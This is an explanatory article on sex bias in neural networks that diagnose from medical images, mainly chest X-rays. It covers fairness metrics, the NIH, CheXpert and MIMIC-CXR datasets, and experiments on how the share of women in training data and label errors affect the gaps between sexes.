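# Sex Bias in Neural Networks That Diagnose from Medical Images

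## How a network diagnoses from an image and how a sex gap is measured

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns filters for local image patterns from many labelled examples. It combines the filters' outputs, layer by layer, into a score for each diagnosis. Researchers have trained CNNs on chest X-rays, brain and heart scans, and photographs of skin, and on some tasks the networks do about as well as specialists. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared a CNN with three radiologists on 500 chest X-ray examinations. The CNN did better than all three at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs.

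A network can perform well on average but worse for one sex. Sex bias here means a difference between male and female patients in how often the network errs or what kind of errors it makes. *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025), a tutorial for researchers, reports differences between patient groups in every branch of the field, from X-rays and MRI to skin photographs and tissue slides. Most of the published work concerns chest X-rays, so a chest X-ray is a natural example for showing how these networks operate.

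### From pixels to a diagnosis

Suppose a doctor orders a frontal chest X-ray to look for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The X-ray is stored as a grid of roughly 3,000 by 2,000 brightness values. Processing that many values takes a network a lot of computation, so researchers shrink the image. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) used images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used 256 by 256.

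The first layer of the network consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. The network places each filter over every patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight lying on it and adds up the products. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, the sum is large where the image changes from dark to bright from left to right, and close to zero over an even surface. The resulting map of sums marks vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to such maps and responds to combinations of edges. Later layers build on these combinations, and a filter deep in the network may respond to something like the border of a lung. The network learns its weights from images. It usually starts with weights learned from everyday photographs, and training on X-rays then adjusts them. Irvin and colleagues tried four network designs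 and got the best results from DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers and is also used in much of the later chest X-ray work.

After the last filters the image has become a coarse grid with many numbers at each position. In the version that Wang and colleagues built on another common design, ResNet-50, the grid is 32 by 32 with 2,048 numbers at every point. A pooling step reduces the grid to a single list, for instance by taking the average or the maximum of each number over all positions. This list of 2,048 numbers is the feature vector, z. Each diagnosis has its own weights w and a constant b, and the network turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

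score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + b)))

The chest X-ray networks of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues output fourteen such scores, one for each label. A network reports a diagnosis when the score is above a chosen threshold. If a patient scores 0.37 for pneumothorax, the network reports pneumothorax at a threshold of 0.30 but not at 0.40. For each diagnosis, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced detecting disease against avoiding false alarms on a separate set of images.

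The network receives only the image, not the patient's sex, and the same weights and threshold apply to everyone. This does not guarantee equal treatment. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving a group attribute out of the input achieves little when other features carry the same information.

### What standard training minimises

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For a true label y (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and a score s, it is

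loss = −(y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s))

A diseased patient who scores 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Training goes through the images in small batches and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training images without regard to group.

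With two sexes, that average splits into two parts:

average loss = (share of women × average loss in women) + (share of men × average loss in men)

Suppose that 41% of the images in a training set come from women. Network A has an average loss of 0.30 in both sexes, while network B has 0.20 in men and 0.42 in women. The overall average is 0.30 for A and 0.29 for B, so standard training favours B, and anyone who sees only the overall average will think B is slightly better for everybody. Group balancing, which samples the training data so that each group appears equally often, would reverse the order, with 0.30 for A and 0.31 for B. But balancing changes only the weight of each group in the average. If B's loss in women were 0.38, its balanced average would be 0.29, and B would still be favoured.

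Wang and colleagues had the same problem with rare diseases rather than patient groups. Fewer than 1% of their images were labeled as showing pneumonia, and a network trained on the plain loss detected it hardly better than chance, with an AUROC (a measure explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.516. When they gave more weight to images with disease, in inverse proportion to how common those images were, the AUROC rose to 0.633 for pneumonia and from 0.726 to 0.814 for an enlarged heart. Women are far more common in chest X-ray data than pneumonia was here, so reweighting by sex should have a much smaller effect.

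Whether a network must trade accuracy for one sex against accuracy for the other depends on how each sex's images relate to the disease. If the same signs mark the disease in both, the network can learn from men's images what it needs for women's, and a shortage of women in the training data need not make it less accurate for them. If a feature meant disease in men and health in women, the network would learn the majority's pattern, though Petersen and colleagues think this is unlikely with images and deep networks. They find another hypothesis more plausible, that male and female images differ enough to need somewhat different handling, and that training often settles on a solution that suits the larger group even though one network could serve both well.

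Researchers also use averages to choose among trained networks. Most train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall score. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) observe in *MEDFAIR*, a large comparison of training methods, that this tends to select versions that do well on the majority group.

### Measuring performance in each sex

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the network flags at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. If a network has higher sensitivity but lower specificity in women, whether it is better or worse for them depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with a false alarm. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) decline to call either group disadvantaged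 until someone has established how these harms compare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three sick women score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two healthy women score 0.4 and 0.2. The sick woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy woman, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

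When AUROC is computed separately for each sex, it compares women only with other women, so it can miss a gap that appears at a fixed threshold. If every woman's score in the example were 0.1 lower, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.55 the network would catch one of the three sick women instead of two. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern by race in a network they trained to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong on them. There was no significant difference in AUROC between Black and white patients, but at a fixed threshold the network was more likely to classify a sick Black patient as healthy than a sick white one.

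Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% should have the disease, and this should hold in each sex:

Pr(Y = 1 | score = p, sex = g) = p, for every p and each g

If a score of 0.3 corresponds to a real risk of 30% in men and 20% in women, doctors who apply the same threshold to both sexes will act at different levels of risk for men and women.

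A sex gap is a measure of performance in male patients minus the same measure in female patients. If sensitivity is 85% in men and 78% in women, the sex gap is 7 percentage points. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their gaps have the opposite sign. *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the general procedure, which is to split the test patients into groups, compute the measure in each and compare the results.

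The comparison also needs a margin of error. Networks trained on identical data from different random starting points give different gaps, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained five for each dataset and reported the average. The gap also depends on which patients happen to be in the test set. In the larger of the two collections that Zhang and colleagues used, about 2.8% of women's images are labeled pneumothorax, so the test set has roughly 830 positive images from women. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 830 images is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, and by more if several images come from the same woman. A gap of one or two points for a rare disease in a single test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

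### Two standards of fairness

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires that the prediction be independent of group once the true label is known. Write Ŷ for the network's yes-or-no output and Y for the truth. Then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | male, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | female, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, the condition requires equal sensitivity, and for y = 0, equal specificity. Some studies check only y = 1, a weaker condition called equal opportunity. Neither condition requires the network to flag the same share of men and women. Xu and colleagues consider that requirement unreasonable for most diagnostic tasks, since diseases are often more common in one group than another.

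Equalized odds requires a network's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sexes, but it doesn't set how high they must be. A perfect network satisfies it, and so does one that flags nobody, because its sensitivity is zero and its specificity 100% in both sexes. A developer can therefore meet the standard by levelling down, that is, by making the better-served group worse off.

Worst-group fairness takes the level as its object. Let U(h, g) be some measure of how well network h performs in group g, for example AUROC. The standard selects

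the h that maximises the smaller of U(h, men) and U(h, women)

Nobody can search all possible networks for the one that does best for its worst-served group, so Zong and colleagues compare the available networks and call one fairer than another if its worst-served group does better. By this standard, a network with an AUROC of 0.90 in men and 0.84 in women is fairer than one with 0.80 in both, although its sex gap is 0.06 rather than zero. Judged on equality alone, the second network would be fairer. For diagnosis, the worst-group ranking seems more sensible, because women do better with the first network and men's larger gain takes nothing from them. Zong and colleagues see a better case for equality where patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. One weakness of the worst-group ranking, as Xu and colleagues note, is that the result depends on which networks are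 compared.

### Why the standards conflict

Suppose a network meets equalized odds exactly, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both sexes, and 20% of the men tested and 10% of the women have the disease.

| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Have it and the network flags them | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Healthy and the network flags them | 80 | 90 |
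| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 67% | 47% |

The last row gives the positive predictive value, which a doctor holding a positive result might well consider the most relevant number. A positive result is correct two times in three for a man but less than half the time for a woman. To raise this value to 67% for women while still catching 80 of the 100 sick women, the network could flag no more than 40 healthy women. Its specificity would then have to be 95.6% in women against 90% in men, which would violate equalized odds.

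Unequal disease rates like these are normal. Zhang and colleagues report that 4.0% of men's images and 2.8% of women's in one large collection are labeled as showing pneumothorax. In that collection, a network with the example's sensitivity and specificity would be correct in 25% of its positive results for men and 19% for women.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that diseased people have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

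The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group with the disease, a the average score of its diseased members and c the average score of its healthy ones. Calibration makes the average score in the whole group equal to p, so

p = p·a + (1 − p)·c, which rearranges to p·(1 − a) = (1 − p)·c

If a and c are the same for men and women but p differs, the equation can hold for both sexes only when a = 1 and c = 0, which means prediction is perfect. Allowing a small tolerance does not remove the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal disease rates.

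The theorem concerns equal average scores, a stricter condition than equal sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. The network in the table is calibrated if it gives flagged men a score of 0.67, cleared men 0.05, flagged women 0.47 and cleared women 0.02, the true frequencies of disease in those groups. With a threshold of 0.3, its yes-or-no output satisfies equalized odds. But the average score is 0.54 for sick men and 0.38 for sick women, and a threshold between 0.47 and 0.67 would flag men but no women. Worst-group fairness has no comparable impossibility theorem, as Zhang and colleagues note, though someone must still choose which measure of performance to use.

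### Three collections of chest X-rays

Three public datasets recur throughout the research on sex gaps, all from hospitals in the United States.

| Dataset | Source and years | Images | Patients | Recorded as female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 43.5% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | 40.6% |
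| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | 47.8% |

The shares of women come from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who used very slightly smaller versions of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. ChestX-ray14 is an enlarged version of ChestX-ray8, which Wang and colleagues released with eight diseases, and some papers still use the older name for the larger dataset. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, explain that every patient in MIMIC-CXR had a chest X-ray in the emergency department. The dataset also includes these patients' other chest X-rays from the same years. These datasets are old for the field but still in use. For example, *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses MIMIC-CXR, with newer labels, as its main dataset.

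Several hundred thousand images are too many for doctors to label by hand, so in all three datasets software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had already written. Irvin and colleagues' program searches each report's summary for mentions of fourteen findings. It uses rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then merges the mentions into one label per finding. For example, a report that mentions "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and old rib fractures gets negative labels for effusion and pneumothorax and a positive label for fracture. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" gets an uncertain label.

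Researchers must then decide how to count uncertain labels, which can be numerous. In CheXpert, uncertain labels for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, are almost twice as common as positive ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues count uncertain findings, and findings not mentioned in the report, as negative. How uncertain labels are counted may affect results. In Irvin and colleagues' trials, the AUROC for collapsed lung tissue was 0.811 when uncertain labels were counted as negative and 0.858 when they were counted as positive, but the validation set had only 200 examinations and the margins of error overlap.

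The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the finding. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, had a radiologist read 687 reports and compared the results with the software's. The software scored 0.97 for detecting mentions of fluid around the lungs, on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.53 for "No Finding", the label meant for X-rays without disease. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labeled "No Finding", and the label was correct for 64.1% of them.

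Even if the program read every report correctly, some labels could still be wrong, because a report records a doctor's opinion. The Boston radiologists could see the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images, so some labels probably rest on information that a single X-ray does not contain. An AUROC on these datasets measures how well the network agrees with the program's reading of the doctor's opinion. Label errors are also one possible explanation for gaps between groups.

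### What the recorded sex can show

Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy, while gender refers to a person's identity and social role. Medical imaging papers use the words almost interchangeably. For instance, Xu and colleagues illustrate a split by "gender" with a male and a female group. Nearly all the studies use recorded sex, the male or female entry in the patient's record.

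That entry is enough to show that a network performs differently in two groups of patients. It doesn't specify whether the recorded sex comes from sex assigned at birth, a legal document or the patient's own account, and it can't be used to study transgender, non-binary or intersex patients separately. Nor does it separate bodily differences from other differences between the men and women who get X-rays at a given hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, 42.6% of women's images are labeled "No Finding", compared with 37.1% of men's. The women may have been healthier, doctors may have sent them for X-rays with milder complaints, or the labeling software may have made different mistakes on their reports.

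Predictions, true labels and group membership are not enough to settle such questions. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes, which might call for different judgements about fairness, can produce exactly the same joint pattern of all three. Any measure computed from these alone then has the same value in both situations. To find a cause, researchers have to change something, most obviously the share of women in the training data, and see whether the gap changes.

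## Chest X-ray networks trained mostly on one sex

The most direct way to test whether a shortage of women in training data causes a sex gap is to create the shortage on purpose. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, based in Argentina, did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2020. Several later studies borrowed their design.

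### How the experiment worked

In the main experiment, Larrazabal and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 to score fourteen conditions in the NIH ChestX-ray14 images, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. They trained versions on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women, then measured each version's AUROC on men and women separately.

They also used the same total number of images in every training set, and equal numbers of cases of each disease in the men's and women's images. Unequal numbers of cases would make the comparison misleading. If the women's images contained fewer cases of pneumothorax, a network trained on women would have less to learn from and would do worse on pneumothorax, regardless of any differences between male and female chests.

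The team trained the networks on each of 20 random splits of the data. Each split had 48,568 images for NIH and 27,147 for CheXpert. The NIH collection has only 48,780 images of women, so the NIH figure probably includes the images set aside for testing. The team used CheXpert to check the NIH results, and two other network designs, ResNet and Inception-v3, to check the results from DenseNet-121.

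### What happened to the missing sex

When tested on women, networks trained only on men had lower AUROCs than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true when they were tested on men. Each comparison tested both networks on the same patients, so the result can't arise merely because one sex is harder to diagnose. The same tendency appeared with the other two designs and on the CheXpert images.

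Larrazabal and colleagues found that a milder imbalance also had an effect. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC across all the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But networks trained on a balanced set performed about as well for each sex as networks trained only on that sex, with no significant difference between the two.

The word "significant" gives little indication here of how large the drop was. The article shows its AUROCs in graphs, and its text reports the direction of the differences and the results of statistical tests. In a follow-up on COVID-19, *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) describe the bias as slight and the worsening as not large. The statistical significance is probably somewhat overstated, because the team's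 test treats the 20 splits as independent, although they come from one pool of images and overlap heavily.

### Why the balanced result matters for collecting data

Suppose a hospital can afford to label 40,000 X-rays. The balanced result suggests that a set with 20,000 images of each sex should serve women about as well as 40,000 images of women, and men about as well as 40,000 images of men. Going from a mostly male set to a balanced one would then improve diagnosis for women with little or no loss for men. If each sex instead did best when the network trained only on that sex, every woman added in place of a man would improve diagnosis for women and worsen it for men, and the hospital might do better to train two separate networks.

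It also suggests that one network can handle both sexes, as Petersen and colleagues supposed. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity helps a network generalise and should be a priority for anyone who builds a medical image database. But a small loss for men could go unnoticed in 20 noisy runs.

Enzo Ferrante, the senior author of the 2020 study, gave more specific advice with Echeveste in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). They recommend counting the examples of each disease in each group, since a dataset can be balanced overall and still contain few women with a particular condition. They also recommend keeping the mix the same in the training and validation images, and if possible in every small batch. Developers often stop training when performance on the validation images stops improving, so a skewed validation set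 can bias the network even if the training set is balanced.

### The proposed cause

Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in data distribution. Male and female chests differ in structure, so a network trained on men is tested on a different kind of image when the patients are women. Machine learning researchers call this a domain adaptation problem and have developed methods for the similar case of moving a network from one type of image to another. The team calls for new algorithms that can handle an imbalance between the sexes, especially where balanced data are hard to get. They give the example of ABIDE, a collection of brain scans for research on autism, which doctors diagnose more often in boys.

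The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Irene Chen, then a doctoral student at MIT who had no part in the study, offered another in an interview with the health news site STAT (Robbins, 2020, *AI systems are worse at diagnosing disease when training data is skewed*). She pointed out that women may have their X-rays earlier or later in the course of a disease than men do. A network trained on men would then have learned from a different stage of the disease as well as different bodies. Matching the number of cases doesn't remove this difference, because a faint pneumothorax and a large one each count as one case. The experiment therefore shows that men's and women's images differ in some way that affects the network's diagnoses, but it doesn't identify the difference.

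Larrazabal and colleagues also criticised regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration had published documents on sex differences in clinical trials and medical devices, but as of March 2020 its guidelines for certifying computer-aided detection systems did not explicitly list sex or gender among the patient characteristics that a test should report. The team also criticised public image collections, most of which did not give each patient's sex. Their examples included MIMIC-CXR, though Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues analysed that collection by sex in the same year.

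### How far the result applies to ordinary datasets

Hardly anyone would train a chest X-ray network on men alone. Women account for more than 40% of the images in both the NIH and CheXpert datasets. The study tested no share of women between 25% and 50%, so it is unclear whether the harm seen at 25% fades steadily as the share rises or is mostly gone by 35%. Either way, the imbalance in these two datasets should do less harm than the mildest imbalance tested, so it is unlikely to explain a large sex gap in a network trained on all the images.

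More extreme imbalances occur elsewhere in medicine. Robbins cites a DeepMind model that predicted sudden kidney failure from the records of US veterans. About 6% of the patients were women, and the model did worse on them. It did not use images, but an imaging project at a veterans' hospital could easily have a similar share of women.

Because the total number of images was fixed, the share of women and the number of women always fell together. In a set of 40,000 images, lowering the share of women from 50% to 25% lowers the number of their images from 20,000 to 10,000. A developer with 80,000 images, 25% of them from women, would still have 20,000 images of women. The experiment can't show whether such a developer's networks would do worse on women, because it didn't test the share and the number separately. The study also measured only AUROC, so it can't show whether the networks would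 miss more sick women at a fixed threshold.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 0, 50 and 100% women in the training data. The mix mattered a good deal for some diseases, but some gaps persisted whatever the mix. The next section discusses these persistent gaps.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks that detect COVID-19 and did not find it. They used 700 X-rays from 700 COVID-19 patients of the Spanish hospital group HM Hospitales, and varied the share of women among them from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. Each experiment added 700 X-rays of other people, half men and half women, from a subset of the NIH collection. A DenseNet-161 network had to distinguish the COVID-19 patients from people with normal lungs, people with other kinds of pneumonia,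 or a mixture of both. They ran each version five times.

| Comparison | Lowest mean accuracy | Highest mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 against normal lungs | 97.6% (60% women) | 98.4% (10% women) |
| COVID-19 against other pneumonia | 97.2% (100% women) | 98.9% (0% women) |
| COVID-19 against both | 97.0% (60% women) | 98.6% (0% women) |

The percentages in brackets refer to the COVID-19 patients. The differences show no steady trend and are under two percentage points, which in some settings is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that sex did not bias their system.

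This is weaker evidence against an effect than it first appears. The article reports accuracy for men and women together, so a loss in one sex could cancel a gain in the other. The test images also seem to have come from the same mix as the training images. If so, the version with only male COVID-19 patients was never tested on a woman with the disease. Every woman in that version was a control, so a network that could recognise a woman's chest could label her correctly without using any signs of disease.

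The source of the images is also a problem, because all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the controls came from an institution in another country. A network could score well by recognising differences in equipment or image processing, which do not depend on the patient's sex. Accuracy of 97 to 99% also leaves little room for a sex effect to appear.

Age had a more consistent effect in the same study. Networks trained on a single age band were most accurate for patients of similar age. But the bands ranged from 58 to 1,496 images per class, so part of the effect may come from differences in the amount of data.

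### Knee ultrasound

Mendez, Jafarpisheh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound*, ran the same kind of experiment on knee ultrasound. They collected 5,000 images from clinics in Ontario, Canada, and trained a CNN called EfficientNet-B4 to detect swelling of a fluid-filled pouch in the joint. The collection had 1,250 images in each of four groups: men and women, with and without the swelling. An experienced sonographer checked every image, so the labels do not depend on software that reads reports.

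On a test set of both sexes, the network trained only on men was 84.0% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the one trained only on women and 87.7% for the one trained on both. The network trained only on men was about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than either of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.6, which Mendez and colleagues calculated by resampling the test images 5,000 times. Training only on women worked as well as training on both sexes. Even on images of men, the network trained on women was more accurate than the one trained on men.

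The results by sex suggest a different reading. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 84.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Women | Men | 87.4% | 89.6% | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| Both | Men | 87.5% | 89.1% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
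| Men | Women | 83.3% | 81.8% | 89.8% | 85.8% |
| Women | Women | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Both | Women | 87.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 87.9% |

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of test images with and without the condition. The published figures are consistent only if about 82% of the test images showed swelling, although the article describes an even split. On such a test set, a network can raise its accuracy by flagging many knees. The network trained on women flagged more of the men, both sick and healthy, and its accuracy rose even though it gave a false alarm for nearly one in four healthy men.

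When sick and healthy knees were weighted equally, results for each sex were best after training on its own images, and mixed training came within half a point. The AUROCs followed the same order. In men they were 0.850 after training on men, 0.845 after training on both and 0.833 after training on women. In women they were 0.858 after training on men, 0.879 after training on both and 0.881 after training on women. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays. The knee results suggest that leaving a sex out of training altogether lowers its AUROC by about 0.02.

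These figures also call for some caution. The AUROC for the whole test set was about 0.92, well above the values for men and women separately, which is hard to explain when the test set contains both sexes in equal numbers. Mendez and colleagues also don't report keeping the training sets the same size, so the mixed set may have been twice as large as the others.

Other studies have found that male-only and female-only training have asymmetric effects. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found a larger gap between the sexes after training on men alone than after training on women alone. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) found that a CNN trained on brain scans tended to improve for both men and women when the training data included more women.

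### When the mix matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* why the composition of the training data sometimes has a large effect and sometimes almost none. One experiment used MIMIC-CXR and a single finding, fluid around the lungs. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 33,237 randomly chosen X-rays, about half of them from women. They then continued training on 22,353 more, varying the share of women from 0 to 100%, and averaged the results over nine runs.

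The share of women in the second stage made almost no difference. Increasing a sex's share from 0% to 100% raised the AUROC for that sex by 0.002 on average. The same change raised AUROC by 0.012 when the groups were frontal and side views, and by 0.016 when they were images from portable and fixed scanners. In a collection of skin photographs, the same change in a sex's share raised AUROC by 0.032, so the small effect of sex in X-rays does not extend to all medical images.

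Their explanation concerns the feature vector z, the list of numbers that the network computes before its final score. Let ε be the largest difference, between sick men and sick women, in the probability that z falls in any particular region. A network flags a patient when z falls in a certain region, so its sensitivity in women can differ from its sensitivity in all sick patients by at most ε. Now take two networks with the same filters but different final weights, one trained on few women and the other on many. Each network's sensitivity in women lies within ε of its overall sensitivity, and therefore

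difference in women's sensitivity ≤ difference in overall sensitivity + 2ε

Alloula and colleagues state the bound for accuracy. If sick men and sick women have nearly the same feature vectors, and so do healthy men and healthy women, changing the mix can't change accuracy much for either sex. In the experiments, the mix usually mattered more for groups whose vectors were further apart, although the bound does not require it to matter when vectors differ. How rare a group had been in the first stage of training did not reliably predict how much it gained from extra images in the second.

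This is compatible with the 2020 result because the networks had different earlier training. The all-male networks of Larrazabal and colleagues started from everyday photographs and had never processed a woman's X-ray, while those of Alloula and colleagues had already learned from roughly 16,000 X-rays of women. A final dataset skewed toward one sex probably does less harm to a network that has already learned from both. Alloula and colleagues also adapted two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO, each trained on over a million images. Balancing the final training data by sex had little effect, but balancing it by type of view or procedure raised average accuracy in the groups concerned by about three percentage points.

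## Why equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap

Balancing the training data did not make chest X-ray networks equally accurate for both sexes. In the NIH images, networks detected pneumothorax less well in women than in men even when every training image came from a woman, so a shortage of women in the training data can't explain the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), at the Technical University of Denmark, tested the likely explanations one at a time.

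### Choosing one image per patient

The team first changed how they sampled images from the NIH and CheXpert collections, because some patients appear far more often than others. One NIH patient has 184 images and one CheXpert patient has 89. If a random split puts an easily diagnosed man with 184 images in the test set, his images alone can raise the men's AUROC. If it puts him in the training set, the network may learn features specific to him. Over half of sick patients have more than five images, compared with less than a quarter of healthy controls.

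The labels are probably least reliable for patients who have many X-rays. A radiologist who compares a new X-ray with an earlier one may write only "no change from previous", and labeling software can misread this as "No Finding" even if the earlier image showed disease.

Weng and colleagues therefore kept one frontal image per patient, choosing one labeled positive for the disease under study if there was one. They put 60% of the patients in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 30% in the test set, and repeated the split ten times. For each disease, they trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of three equally sized training sets, with 0%, 50% and 100% women. Within each split, they tested all three networks on the same patients, half of them women. Later studies of the same datasets, including *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), have adopted this way of choosing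 images.

### Label errors

The choice of image made a considerable difference. Preferring positive images gave consistently higher AUROCs than choosing one image per patient at random, especially on NIH. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that many "No Finding" labels are wrong, but there may be a simpler reason. A random choice sometimes picks an X-ray from before a patient's pneumothorax developed or after it healed, and that patient is then counted as healthy. Preferring positive images removes these cases and gives the network more examples of disease, which could raise the AUROC even if every label were right.

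People who looked at the images found more direct evidence of label errors. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed images for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) and found that the share of positive NIH labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues compared the NIH labels with three sets of labels from experts who had read the images in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023). Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it was slight or absent.

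Such errors could create a sex gap even if the network worked equally well for everyone. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.90 in both sexes, but 10% of the men and 20% of the women labeled as having the disease are actually healthy. A healthy person with a wrong label outscores another healthy person only half the time, so the measured values are

men: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

women: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

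Label errors equally common in both sexes would lower the two values equally. To explain the NIH gap, the errors would have to be more common in women, but Cheplygina and colleagues don't give their results by sex. In MIMIC-CXR, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes in how often the "No Finding" label was correct. Label errors are therefore a possible cause of the NIH gap, but there isn't much evidence for this.

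### The same disease, opposite gaps

Six diseases have labels in both NIH and CheXpert. If the ratio of men to women in the training data were the only cause of the gaps, models should always perform better on the sex that supplied the training images. For most combinations of disease and dataset, this did not happen, and in several cases models performed better on the same sex whatever the ratio.

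For pneumothorax, the models performed better on men in the NIH dataset with all three training mixes, but better on women in CheXpert. This reversal is hard to explain by a pneumothorax simply being more difficult to see in a woman's chest, because women's anatomy doesn't change between hospitals. Anatomy could still matter in combination with something local, such as the equipment or the way staff position patients, or it could have a small effect everywhere that a larger local factor hides. The NIH results varied more, probably because the test sets were smaller, but the researchers still describe the advantage for men there as significant.

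### Breast tissue

Before the 2023 study, breast tissue was the leading anatomical explanation. It absorbs some of the X-rays, so the lung behind it is underexposed. Radiologists have written about this problem since at least 1958. Ferrante and Echeveste note that breast shadows can hide an opacity in the lung or confuse the person reading the image, especially near the base of the lungs. Ganz, Holm and Feragen suggested in 2021 that the same shadows might make networks less accurate for women. Feragen also co-wrote the 2023 study, which tested the idea.

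Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts, and trained and tested networks on the cropped images. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and on NIH the networks still did better on men than on women.

Breast shadows over the lower lungs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The crop was crude, though, and because breasts differ in size and position, some tissue may have remained in the images. The crop also removed the lower part of the lungs. If that part is more informative in one sex than in the other, losing it would change the gap for reasons unrelated to shadows. A better experiment would remove the shadow and keep the lung, but this is much harder to do. The opposite gap on CheXpert also suggests that shadows are not the main cause, since women's images in that dataset contain breast shadows too.

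### Swapping the datasets

A gap can come from what a network has learned or from the images used to test it. To separate these causes, Weng and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumothorax, using equal numbers of men and women from either NIH or CheXpert, and tested them on the other dataset as well. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever dataset the network had trained on.

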